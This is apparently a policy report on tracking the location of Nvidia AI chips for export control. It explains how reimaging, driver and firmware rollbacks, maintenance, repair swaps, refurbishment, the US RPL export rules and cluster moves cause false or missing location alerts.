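| Sends a list of the host's hardware | 1 hour |
| Runs the integrity check | 24 hours |

Operators can change all three intervals and switch off the hardware list and the integrity check. At the default setting, a 20-minute restart leaves a gap of about 20 health reports. A regulator who required only one report a day would probably not notice the gap.

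The agent also has an offline mode, in which it writes its data to files on the host for a set time and sends nothing out. If a host runs the agent only in this mode, it sends no reports on its chips, even though the agent is collecting complete data about them.

### What reinstalling the host erases

Reimaging erases a host's disk and writes a fresh copy of the operating system to it. This removes the agent, the credential and the site label. The chips' record then depends on what the operator puts in the new system.

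| The new system has | Result for the host's eight chips | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | Silent | Until somebody installs the agent |
| An agent but an expired token | Silent | Until somebody supplies a new token |
| An agent and a valid token, but no label | Reporting, with the site "Unassigned" | Until somebody adds the label |
| An agent and a valid token, but another site's label | Wrong-place alert | Until somebody corrects the label |
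| An agent, a valid token and the right label | A gap in reporting | About as long as the reinstall |

A host can report the wrong site if its installation script was copied from another site. If a company writes the script in Dublin and reuses it in Warsaw without changing the compute zone, every host it reinstalls in Warsaw will report Dublin as its site.

Tokens have an expiration date, and operators can revoke them early, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. If an operator saves one token in its standard disk image, every host reinstalled from that image after the token expires will fail to enroll. The agent gives a specific error for an expired or revoked token, so a technician can quickly find the cause from the log. A new system may also have firewall rules that block the agent's connection, which Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* lists among the first things to check.

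Operators who use Kubernetes, a program for managing large groups of hosts, can avoid much of this work. They store the token once for the whole cluster, and with the setup in Nvidia's *Helm Installation*, each GPU host enrolls automatically. A reinstalled host that rejoins the cluster should enroll again without a technician if the token is still valid. But if the operator leaves the label out of the cluster's settings, the agent keeps whatever value it already has. That can work for years, but the value is lost if somebody erases the disk.

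#### Rented machines

Reimaging is routine for clouds that rent out whole machines, because a new customer must not be able to read the previous customer's data. Nvidia's Infra Controller is a program for managing such machines. According to Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*, when a customer leaves, the program restarts the host into a temporary system, disconnects it from the customer's network, erases the drives and checks the hardware. A host whose drives fail to erase stays out of service until somebody fixes the problem.

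The next customer chooses the new operating system. From then on, the operator or the customer is responsible for the installed software, according to Nvidia's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, so the reporting agent returns only if one of them installs it. Between customers, there may be no agent unless the operator has added one to the temporary system. If a cloud has spare capacity, its unrented chips could send no reports for weeks.

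The number of reinstalls depends on how long customers stay. A cloud with 1,000 eight-chip hosts, all rented, would erase about 33 hosts (267 chips) a day if the average rental lasted 30 days, but fewer than three hosts a day if it lasted a year. A small cloud with short rentals could therefore reimage its hosts more often than a hyperscaler does.

#### Duplicate records and software faults

A reinstalled host can look like a different machine. Linux normally generates a new machine ID during installation, and the service requires this ID at enrollment, according to the release notes for version 1.9. A location system that matched hosts by machine ID alone would list the host twice, once as offline and once as new. Nvidia's *Force Deleting and Rebuilding Hosts* explains that some updates to Infra Controller also require an operator to delete a host's record and discover the machine again.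 The chips' serial numbers stay the same in both cases, so a regulator would do better to track those.

However, software faults can make serial-number records wrong or incomplete. Version 1.3 fixed a fault that caused duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips to appear in the inventory. Before version 1.4, if the driver's management software couldn't detect one GPU, the agent failed to send the initial information for the whole host, so one faulty chip could keep seven healthy ones out of the inventory. In version 1.9, Nvidia fixed a fault that prevented Kubernetes hosts from enrolling when the agent couldn't read the machine ID.

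Since version 1.7, operators have been able to set the service to remove hosts automatically after a chosen time offline. The feature is off by default and keeps an audit trail. A regulator would need that trail to identify removed hosts that never enrolled again, because they would no longer appear on the live list.

Erasing the disk doesn't affect the secret key inside a chip. A ping-based system would still need host software to relay messages between the landmark server and the chip, so a reinstall could interrupt it too. But once that software was running again, a ping could confirm the chip's location without a typed label.

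### Why operators go back to an older driver

A new driver can make jobs crash, slow them down or break a program that a customer depends on. Going back to the version that worked is often the quickest remedy. Waiting for a fix does a lot of harm when thousands of hosts are working on one job. Meta explained in 2024 that even a slightly slow host is extremely damaging to such jobs, and that keeping the hosts in a cluster consistent is important for debugging and avoiding incidents. If one host receives a new driver and the rollout then stops, engineers may roll that host back just to match its neighbors.

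There appears to be no public figure for how often operators roll back drivers or firmware on AI hosts. Meta automatically withdraws upgrades that fail, but its 2024 account doesn't give a rate. *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters* (Ding, Gao and colleagues) studied millions of upgrades at Meta, but it counted those that ran out of time, not those that engineers later reversed.

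The rollback method greatly affects the location record. If a technician replaces only the driver, the credential and site label stay on the disk, and the chips stop reporting only during the work. Restoring an old disk image brings back everything the disk held when it was copied. If the host has moved since then, its old site label returns with the old driver.

An old image can also contain software too old for the agent. Before enrolling a host, the agent checks for driver version 510 or newer and version 4.2.3 or newer of Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), Nvidia's monitoring software. The driver minimum should rarely matter for recent chips, because version 510 dates from early 2022 and Hopper and Blackwell chips need newer drivers to run at all. But the minimum could exclude an A100 from 2020 on a host that nobody has updated for years.

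The DCGM minimum is more likely to cause problems, because a disk image can combine an acceptable driver with a much older version of the monitoring software. A technician can override the failed check and enroll the host anyway, but the agent is not guaranteed to work properly.

Rolling back only some of the software can also cause problems. In many eight-GPU servers, separate switch chips connect the accelerators. The software for those switches must come from the same release branch as the driver, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. The cloud company DigitalOcean reports in *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* that a mismatch often prevents the switch software from starting. The accelerators then can't run their usual jobs, but the agent may still be able to read their serial numbers and report them on time.

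### Why a firmware downgrade can fail the integrity check

Nvidia runs the Fleet Intelligence integrity check once a day or whenever an operator asks. The agent sends Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service the chip's signed fingerprints of its firmware and configuration, which Nvidia calls measurements. The service compares the measurements with a reference manifest, a list of expected values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail.

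The comparison depends on the version. If a chip is running genuine older firmware, and Nvidia still provides valid reference values for that version, the chip should pass. A downgrade causes a failure only when something else is wrong. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists several causes that can affect an honest chip:

- Nvidia has no reference values for the chip's driver or firmware version.
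- The certificate for those reference values has expired or is no longer valid. Nvidia's advice is to update to a newer version, which is exactly what an operator who has just rolled back wants to avoid.
- The measurements don't match. Tampering can cause this, but so can incorrect settings, and Nvidia recommends resetting the chip, reloading the driver and trying again.
- The chip's own certificate has expired, in which case Nvidia tells the user to find a replacement.
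- The network fails during the check.

Nvidia wrote the guide for confidential computing, a mode that protects data while the chip processes it. Fleet Intelligence uses the same technology outside that mode, so the causes are probably similar. The guide doesn't indicate how common each cause is.

Suppose an operator updates the firmware on 100 Blackwell hosts, which hold 800 chips, on Monday. On Tuesday, Nvidia revokes the certificate for the old version's reference values because of a security flaw. On Wednesday, the operator returns all the hosts to the old firmware because training jobs have been crashing. By Thursday evening, all 800 chips have failed their daily check, although none has moved. A location system that accepts replies only from chips with a recent pass would also stop confirming where they are.

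The detailed result can help an investigator distinguish a driver rollback from tampering. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match, and the reason for revoking a driver's reference certificate. If the measurements match a known version whose certificate Nvidia has revoked, a rollback is a plausible explanation. If they match no known version, the investigator has more reason to suspect tampering. Even a plausible rollback needs follow-up, because old firmware may have a published security hole that a smuggler could use to attack the chip's key.

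Nvidia does not support downgrading HGX Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on servers that use its Secure AI features, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. For one protected mode, Nvidia advises customers to use version 1.7.0 because version 1.6.0 might make a GPU disappear from the host during startup. A GPU that disappears this way can't report until somebody restarts it successfully or changes the firmware.

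A customer who rents GPUs may not know that the firmware has changed. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, by two Nvidia engineers (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), lists "invisible" states beneath the customer's software among the main challenges of running large fleets in other companies' data centers. If the customer runs the agent and the cloud company controls the firmware, whoever receives the failed check may be unable to explain it.

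Only the two newest generations of chip have the daily check:

| Generation | Examples | Can report to Fleet Intelligence | Daily integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence doesn't run this check on the H200s that US officials have cleared for sale to China, so those chips can't fail it. A driver rollback on an H200 host might stop the chips from reporting, but it won't cause an integrity alert. Without the check, however, the service has no cryptographic evidence that an H200 on its list is genuine.

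Infra Controller's separate check of the host's startup software shows how much work a strict comparison can create. The check, which is off by default, compares measurements from each startup with approved ones from an earlier startup. Nvidia groups the approved values by manufacturer, model and version of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the host. After a BIOS change there may be no approved values to compare with, in which case the host waits for an operator to approve new ones, retrying every minute for up to ten years. Nvidia's *Measured Boot Attestation* recommends the method mainly for stable environments, because the measurements can change often.

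### How often hosts go down for maintenance

Meta reported in 2024 that it had more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation and 50 different components to update, and that it carried out thousands of disruptive tasks on AI hosts every day. It took a small number of servers out of service at a time, applied all the updates that were due and moved on to the next group.

*PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent targets for Meta, which aims to put a new operating system on its whole fleet within 45 days and new firmware within 90 days. The fleet has millions of servers of all kinds, so its AI hosts may be on a faster or slower schedule.

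Ding and colleagues found that an individual operating-system or firmware upgrade typically takes one to two hours. Upgrades to the kernel, the core of the operating system, often take less than 30 minutes. The study covered firmware for parts such as disks, network cards and the host's startup system, so the times may not apply to a GPU's own firmware.

Maintenance this short wouldn't trigger an alert under a grace period of even one day, but hosts that don't come back on time could. Meta gives each rack a fixed window and wants at least 95% of upgrades to finish within it. In a comparison covering nearly a million upgrades over a month, 6.6% failed to finish under Meta's old scheduling method, compared with 2.8% under a new method that predicts how long each upgrade will take.

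When a server is late finishing an upgrade, Meta marks it for repair and moves its work elsewhere. Meta's engineers can't easily tell whether the server is slow or broken without inspecting it, and a regulator would have even less information. If the hardware has failed, the server may be out of service for much longer than the upgrade would have taken.

#### An example with 100,000 chips

Take a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each host, and suppose that the operator reimages every host with a new operating system over 45 days:

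100,000 chips ÷ 8 = 12,500 hosts

12,500 hosts ÷ 45 days ≈ 278 hosts a day

100,000 chips ÷ 45 days ≈ 2,222 chips a day

If each host is down for two hours, about 185 chips, or 0.2% of the fleet, are offline at any moment. Nearly all of them come back online the same day.

Now assume that 1% of the hosts fail to enroll again. There is no published rate to support this number, and the true one could be much higher or lower. On this assumption, roughly three hosts a day don't return to the inventory, which adds about 22 silent chips. The total depends on how long each host takes to fix. The table gives the number once the daily additions have built up, with a seven-day grace period:

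| Time to fix each host | Silent chips | Open alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 22 | 0 |
| 7 days | 156 | 0 |
| 14 days | 311 | 156 |
| 45 days | 1,000 | 844 |

An operator who checks for missing hosts every week could therefore prevent all of these alerts. If nobody checks until the rollout is over, 1% of the fleet will be silent. In the earlier illustration, with 500 smuggled chips in a fleet of this size, having 1% of lawful chips silent made two out of three alerts false.

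The estimate applies only while a rollout is under way. Meta's 45 days is a target for finishing each rollout, so it doesn't show how many happen in a year. Operators can also upgrade a system without erasing the disk. The credential and label should then survive, and far fewer hosts would have to enroll again.

A firmware upgrade also leaves the disk unchanged. A rollout spread over 90 days would reach about 139 hosts a day, containing 1,111 chips. If each host received one upgrade and 2.8% missed the window, as in Meta's newer results, about four hosts a day, containing 31 chips, would enter the repair queue.

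Fleet Intelligence lets operators mute alerts, but a mute rule always applies to the whole fleet. Muting lost-connection alerts for the 278 hosts due for maintenance today would also hide the alert if any of the other 12,222 disappeared.

### Whole-cluster updates and old systems at smaller operators

Large operators stagger maintenance to keep most of their machines available. *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* (Kutlay, 2026) describes a scheduler at the cloud company Akamai that limits how many hosts go down at once. Smaller operators have less need for this. Meta noted that operators of smaller environments can often update a whole cluster in a single maintenance window.

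For some customers of large clouds, maintenance also takes all their machines down at once. Google, which rents out its own AI chips, called TPUs, has an option where it schedules maintenance for every machine in a customer's reservation at the same time, according to Google Cloud's *Manage maintenance events with TPUs in All Capacity mode*.

Suppose a university has 256 accelerators in 32 hosts and reinstalls them all over a weekend. No chip reports on Saturday, but if they all return by Monday, a seven-day grace period prevents any alert. If the token in the disk image has expired, none of the 256 will resume reporting. That would look far worse in the records than the hyperscaler's 1%, because the university's entire fleet would be missing, but one new token could let them all report again. Enrolling every host at once may also exceed the service's request limit, forcing some hosts to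 retry later.

Other small operators rarely update anything. A laboratory may keep the same driver for years because its research software works and it has nobody to repair a failed upgrade. It is unknown how common this is among owners of controlled chips. Old systems have fewer maintenance gaps, but they may be unable to run the agent. In April 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed support only for Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04, versions 8 to 10 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux and two close relatives, and Amazon Linux 2023.

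A laboratory with A100s on Ubuntu 20.04 would need a new operating system to run the agent on a supported platform, and might also need newer versions of the driver and DCGM. If a rule required the agent from a fixed date, chips that had run without interruption for years could fail to report from the first day.

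## Repair returns and replacement chips

A server that doesn't come back after an upgrade may have a broken part. Restarting the job or resetting the chip clears most faults without moving the chip. But when technicians replace a chip, its location record goes wrong because the old chip stops reporting and an unregistered chip starts reporting from the same slot.

### From the first error to the repair depot

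Suppose one of the eight accelerators in a server in Warsaw develops a memory fault. A full repair has seven steps, though most faults end at the third:

1. Detection. The driver logs a numbered error code. The chip usually keeps running and can still report.
2. Removal from service. The scheduling software sends the server no new jobs and lets the current ones finish, which engineers call draining. The server stays on, so all eight chips can report.
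3. Restart or reset. Software restarts the job, resets the chip or reboots the server. Any silence usually lasts minutes.
4. Reseating. A technician switches the server off, takes out the module that holds the chip and fits it again, in case a poor connection caused the fault. All eight chips are silent while the server is off.
5. Swap. If the fault returns, the technician fits a spare module. The seven healthy chips come back online together with the spare, and the faulty chip stays silent.
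6. Shipment. The faulty chip travels to a repair depot, often abroad, with the same customs delays as a new one.
7. Depot. Engineers test the chip, then repair it, refurbish it for another customer or scrap it.

The long silence normally begins when the chip is swapped, but some faults start it earlier. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) sorts error codes by remedy for a cluster of 504 B200 accelerators. A contained memory error requires only restarting the job, and several faults in the links between chips require a reset. Code 79 means that a GPU has "fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer communicate with it, even though nobody has touched the chip. Only a reboot may bring it back.

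Draining can take longer than the repair. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a GPU's control processor failed on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. 23 hours passed between the start of draining and the end of the reboot. Most of a server's chips can keep reporting during such a wait.

Cui and colleagues also write that Delta's engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly report a failed memory repair. Modern GPUs can use a spare row of memory in place of a faulty one, but this repair fails once a section of memory has no spare rows left.

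The number of records affected depends on what the technician takes out:

| Part replaced | Chips that vanish | Unknown chips that appear |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU module | 1 | 1 |
| A baseboard with all its GPUs | 8 | 8 |
| A tray from a 72-GPU rack (GB200 NVL72) | 4 | 4 |
| The rack's copper backplane | None, but all 72 may be off during the work | None |

In the first three rows, some or all of the chips that vanish may be healthy. The backplane in the last row carries data between the 72 chips. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the backplane was still unreliable after extensive testing and that the tools for diagnosing its faults were poor, but they gave no failure rate. Poor diagnosis makes technicians more likely to remove a good tray while looking for a bad connection.

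### What a swap does to the location record

The replacement chip has its own serial number and secret key. Nvidia's agent sends a hardware list every hour, so the new chip in Warsaw would normally appear within about an hour of the server's restart. The slot's record still lists the old chip, which triggers an alert for an identity mismatch. A grace period delays only the second alert, which is for the old chip no longer reporting.

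An investigator who sees both alerts can guess that they belong together, but a long gap between them may hide the connection. If the slot stays empty for three weeks while the operator waits for a part, the old chip becomes overdue long before the new one appears. If a technician replaces the whole server, someone must also reinstall the agent.

If engineers at a repair depot replace a failed power component on a module, the processor and its key stay the same. But the processor and its memory share one package, so a serious memory fault can mean replacing both. The module would then have a new key and might still carry its old serial number. It could look unchanged in a location record that holds only serial numbers but unknown in one that holds only keys.

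#### Refurbished chips

Hardware warranties commonly let the supplier send a new or refurbished replacement and keep the returned part. Under such a warranty, the Warsaw operator has no reason to expect its old chip back. The terms for each module depend on the buyer's contract with Nvidia or with a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro.

Suppose an operator in Warsaw returns a broken chip to its supplier, whose depot in the Netherlands repairs it. Two months later, the supplier uses the chip to replace a broken one in São Paulo. If nobody has closed the Warsaw record, the chip's first report from Brazil triggers a wrong-place alert, even though the reported location is correct and the shipment may be licensed. The Polish operator can prove only that it gave the chip to the supplier, so the investigator also needs the supplier's records.

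A smuggler could imitate this pattern by reporting a working chip as broken, accepting the replacement and selling the original. The supplier can prevent that by requiring the return of the old module and checking it. But a dead chip can't prove its identity by signing a random number at the depot, as a working chip can, so the depot has only the printed serial number, which a smuggler could have moved onto a different dead module.

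Some operators already keep much of the necessary history. *The GPU fleet that fixes itself* (Ahner, 2026) describes how the GPU cloud Nscale gives technicians the hall, rack and slot of each fault and permanently logs every repair in the server's history. For a location check, the log would also have to track each chip. An entry with the old and new serial numbers, the slot, the date and the old chip's destination would connect the two alerts, and a receipt from the depot would confirm that the old chip had arrived.

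### Job interruptions, faults and replacements

Published failure figures mostly count stopped jobs. A large training job uses thousands of chips in lockstep, so a fault in one chip can stop them all. The log records one interruption whether the fix is a restart or a new chip.

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B is the best-known example. On 16,384 H100s over 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and GPU memory caused 72:

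220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year

This is a rate of interruptions per chip. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, but technicians may have replaced more than three chips, since automatic systems can remove a server from a job and leave it for repair later.

Meta's more recent figures are lower on the same measure. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 10% per chip a year for all causes. GPU memory and faulty GPU computation accounted for 205 of the 678 interruptions, or about 3% per chip a year. Some of the 122 faults classed as problems with connections inside servers also involved GPUs, so the true improvement is probably smaller than a fall from 9% to 3%.

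A count of interruptions can also include the same hardware many times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, all involving corrupted calculations, to seven servers. They estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would have one failure every 18 minutes, or an annual rate of about 29% per chip, nearly three times the rate on the smaller job. These rates depend heavily on the job, so they can't simply be applied to another fleet.

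The B200 cluster that Lablup studied had 17 failures in 55 days, an annualized rate of about 22% per chip. Only two of the failures involved GPUs that had fallen off the bus. Another two involved unreachable servers, and five were in a miscellaneous group that included slow performance.

#### From faults to physical repairs

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering training jobs, distinguishes "fatal" failures, which require a reset, repair or replacement, from those after which the same hardware can run again immediately. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software resolved 73% of failures. So at most 27% could have led to a replacement, and a reset may have fixed many of those.

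Automatic recovery is weaker evidence that a chip survived. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 99 failures in one deployment, and software resolved 89 of them. In part of that system, software recovers by moving work to healthy servers, so the job can be running again while the faulty server waits for a technician.

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs. Hardware faults made up 41% of the tickets, software faults 46%, and problems with the building or its environment 13%. The hardware share includes faults in parts other than GPUs, and many of those tickets may have been closed without any part being replaced.

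Other published failure rates vary widely. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's figure of 2% to 5% hardware failures a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs where engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. If that rate is per server, even 0.1% a day equals about 37 failures a year per 100 servers. Neither paper's figure is the share of chips that technicians replaced.

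#### An estimate of the replacement rate

No operator appears to have published an annual replacement rate for H100, B200 or GB200 chips. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned estimate, puts permanent failures of H100-class chips at 2.5% to 6% a year, with a central figure of 4%. Some of these numbers are better supported than others. The paper gets 6% by counting all 148 of Meta's "faulty GPU" interruptions as permanent failures, but it leaves out the 72 memory interruptions. Including them would raise the figure to 9%.

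The argument that only 4% of GPUs fail in a year relies partly on operators keeping 5% of their GPUs as spares and replacing failed ones in three to five days. But even if each replacement took five days, that many spares could cover failures in 1% of the fleet every day, so the number of spares is no evidence that the annual failure rate is as low as 4%.

The memory evidence is better. The same page cites eight failed memory repairs among 608 H100s at Delta in 146 days, or 3.3% a year. With so few events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.5% a year. Delta replaces GPUs that fail this way repeatedly, so some of the GPUs behind these eight failures may have stayed in service.

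| Source | What it counts | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, 2024 | Job interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% per chip |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Job interruptions from the same causes | 3% per chip |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Job interruptions from all causes | 10% per chip |
| Lablup | Recorded failures of all kinds | 22% per chip |
| Delta's H100s | Failed memory repairs | 3.3% per chip |
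| *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* | Estimated permanent failures | 2.5–6% of chips |

The examples below assume that operators replace 4% of their chips a year, with 1% and 9% as alternatives.

#### Nvidia's warranty costs

Repairs have become a much larger expense for Nvidia, but its warranty costs don't measure the failure rate. Club386's *Nvidia GPU warranty claims rise sharply, costing the company $894M in 2025*, citing the newsletter Warranty Week, reports that the cost rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025. Claims increased from 0.17% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth, when Nvidia paid $511 million.

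The last percentage is a share of revenue, though Club386 treats it as the share of graphics cards that needed repair. Dividing $511 million by 0.90% gives about $57 billion of sales in one quarter. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers, so the figure can't describe gaming cards alone. One expensive fault in a large product could also raise the total, even if ordinary chips fail no more often. Most chips that fail in a quarter were sold earlier, so fast-growing sales make the percentage look low.

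### Repair times and spare chips

Large operators often keep spare machines running. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta can reserve a few GPUs as standbys, because requesting a new set from its internal cloud after a failure may take up to five minutes. Lablup describes three spare servers for 60 in use. For bigger systems, Cui and colleagues estimate that operators would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures.

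Standby chips have power and a network connection, so they can report normally. Spare modules in boxes can't, and they need a "stored" entry like any other uninstalled chip. An operator can estimate how many boxed modules it needs:

modules in stock = replacements per day × days to restock

A fleet of 100,000 chips with a 4% annual replacement rate needs about 11 replacements a day. If the supplier restocks in five days, the operator needs about 55 spare modules, plus a margin for weeks with more failures than usual. If restocking takes 90 days, the operator needs nearly 1,000.

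Smaller operators often have to wait for the vendor to fix faulty hardware. *From half a rack to 1MW* (Ceuterickx, 2026) reports that an average of 3% of the email company Proton's hardware arrives dead, and that Proton waits between five days and three months for a fix. Proton runs large storage systems, so these figures may not apply to GPUs. But a lawful chip could also arrive dead and never send a first report from its destination.

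Proton and the physics laboratory CERN also prefer to return failed parts in batches, according to Ceuterickx. This saves staff time, but a chip that fails just after one batch leaves has to wait for the next. It may sit unresponsive in a cupboard at its recorded address for weeks before it leaves for the depot.

Some smaller companies are much faster. Ahner, writing on Nscale's own website, says the company's servers return to service in "hours rather than days". Customers who rent whole servers may not repair anything themselves. In the deployment that *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, the cloud provider promptly fixed most of the server faults, which came from power problems.

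| | Hyperscaler | Smaller operator |
|---|---|---|
| Spares | Standby servers and boxed modules | Few or none, or the cloud provider's |
| Time until the server is working again (assumed) | Hours to 5 days | Hours with a spare, 5 days to 3 months without |
| Who knows where the old chip went | The operator's repair team and the depot | Often only the vendor |

Even an operator with a good repair team could struggle to meet the repair condition for written attestations in the Chip Security Act draft, because mailing a module to an independent depot might not count as direct supervision.

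#### How many alerts repairs could cause

The next table assumes 100,000 chips, a seven-day grace period and a system that treats each removed chip as missing until someone closes its record.

| Chips replaced each year | Swaps a day | Open alerts if records close after 30 days | After 90 days | Never closed, at the end of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | about 60 | about 230 | about 980 |
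| 4% | 11 | about 250 | about 910 | about 3,900 |
| 9% | 25 | about 570 | about 2,050 | about 8,800 |

Every swap also produces an identity mismatch unless the operator registers the new chip. If the operator records swaps promptly, repairs cause few alerts at any of these rates. Otherwise, a 4% replacement rate leaves old chips equal to nearly 4% of the fleet listed as missing after a year. That is close to the 5% at which false alerts far outnumbered real ones in the earlier illustration.

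When an operator switches off a server to replace a broken chip, the server's healthy chips can set off more alerts than the broken one. If every swap at the 4% rate left a server off for 30 days, about 2,000 alerts would be open at a time, seven-eighths of them for healthy chips. The operator could avoid most of these alerts by leaving the server on with its seven working GPUs.

A few servers would account for many of the alerts. Lablup found that three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* found that machines that had failed were more likely to fail again, even after repair. An unreliable server can therefore need several chips replaced within a few months, which might look like a smuggler working through its chips.

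Operators can rarely announce a particular failure in advance. Sun and colleagues' system gave a median warning of 17 to 36 hours for the faults it caught. It caught 42% of failed memory repairs, and 61% of its warnings about them were correct. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that the exact timing of failures is inherently hard to predict, and they rank servers by risk instead. When the ranking was deployed, the riskiest 5% of servers accounted for 64% of later failures. Such a ranking helps operators decide where to keep spares, but most of the servers at the top of it may keep working for months.

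### US export rules for repairs

A license exception lets exporters ship without applying for a license if they meet its conditions. License Exception RPL (15 CFR 740.10) covers repairs and replacements. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* (text of July 2026) lists RPL among the few exceptions that exporters may use for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, including for shipments to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) explains that the list refers to RPL as a whole, rather than to one paragraph within it.

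RPL therefore covers AI chips, but its conditions are strict. BIS's *How to Use License Exception RPL* divides it into two situations. The first is replacing a part for an immediate repair. According to eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the main conditions are:

- Each new part replaces one old part, in equipment that somebody exported lawfully.
- Someone destroys the old part abroad or promptly returns it to the supplier or a foreign firm under the supplier's control.
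- The new part doesn't improve the equipment's performance.
- The exporter doesn't send parts abroad as spares for future use, except to restore a stock that US authorities allowed with the original equipment.
- The original license doesn't require a separate license for replacements.

The ban on new spares affects smaller operators most. They can use RPL to replace a chip after it fails, but not to stock spares that would shorten the next repair. Under the performance condition, a supplier can't use RPL to replace an H100 with a faster H200, so once H100s go out of production, repaired ones will be the main source of replacements.

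The second situation covers whole items. A chip or server sent to the United States or another country for repair may go back to its owner if the repair hasn't improved its performance. The conditions for replacing defective equipment are stricter. The supplier may charge only for transport and labor, and it can't replace equipment worn out from normal use. For most countries in Country Group D:1, a US list based on national-security concerns, the replacement must also come within the warranty period or 12 months of delivery, whichever is shorter.

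The classification of a GPU module matters because wear is treated differently in the two situations. The rule on parts allows worn components to be replaced, and it covers circuit boards with components mounted on them. It seems to cover a single GPU module. It less clearly covers a baseboard with eight GPUs, because it excludes major subsystems made from several such assemblies.

RPL doesn't cover every shipment in a repair. Sending a broken chip from Poland to a depot in another foreign country is a reexport, and whether it needs a license depends partly on where the depot is. Selling the refurbished chip to a new customer needs its own legal basis. RPL may apply again if that customer is replacing a broken chip, but it doesn't cover an ordinary sale.

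The rule also requires less paperwork for AI chips than for some other goods. Exporters of certain military and security-screening equipment must keep records of the repair and the item's location, along with proof that the old part was returned or destroyed. Import papers for certain firearms sent to the United States for repair must include serial numbers. Applying the same requirements to AI chips would give investigators most of what they need to trace a swap.

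#### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore receive a replacement chip in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian GPU cloud in the same building would need a license or an exception.

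The rule also abolished several license exceptions from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. RPL is much older than the AI Diffusion Rule, but the new rule amends the part of the regulations that contains RPL and the list of exceptions for AI chips, so exporters need to check the revised wording before relying on the July text. A separate new control requires a license for chips in data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and exporters can't assume a repair exception removes that requirement.

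In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on chips for companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. It allows "bona fide operators of data centers" to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of advanced chips until further notice, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The guidance doesn't define "bona fide", and permission to service a chip already on site doesn't necessarily cover importing a new one.

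Suppose a Thai university bought an eight-GPU server in 2025, when the purchase needed no US license, and one GPU fails in December 2026. If RPL's wording hasn't changed by then, the supplier could probably send a matching GPU under the rule on parts, because the original export was lawful. The university would have to return or destroy the broken one. Replacing the entire server could be harder, because RPL requires the original equipment to have been exported under "a license or authorization granted by BIS". If the supplier has to apply for a license, the server could be out of service much longer than the repair would take.

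## Moving clusters between sites and changing their network addresses

Relocating a cluster (a group of servers that work together) affects every chip in it, whereas a repair usually removes one chip or one server. Each chip goes offline, travels and comes back online at an address that may not match its record. A network change can also make chips seem to change cities when no hardware has moved.

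### Why operators move working hardware

One reason to move a cluster is to free up power for newer chips. In a history of its infrastructure, Meta (2025) reports that one of its data-center buildings has power in the low tens of megawatts, and that a system of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 140 kW. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kW, so in a building that already uses all its power, installing one Blackwell system means switching off about 14 H100 servers, or 112 chips. Those chips may have years of useful life left, and another site may have power for them.

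Operators have several other reasons to move hardware:

- A lease ends. An operator that rents space in somebody else's data center may have to clear the hall by a fixed date.
- Consolidation. Large training jobs need thousands of chips close together, so an owner of several small clusters may want to combine them.
- Cheaper electricity. Savings on power can eventually pay for the move.
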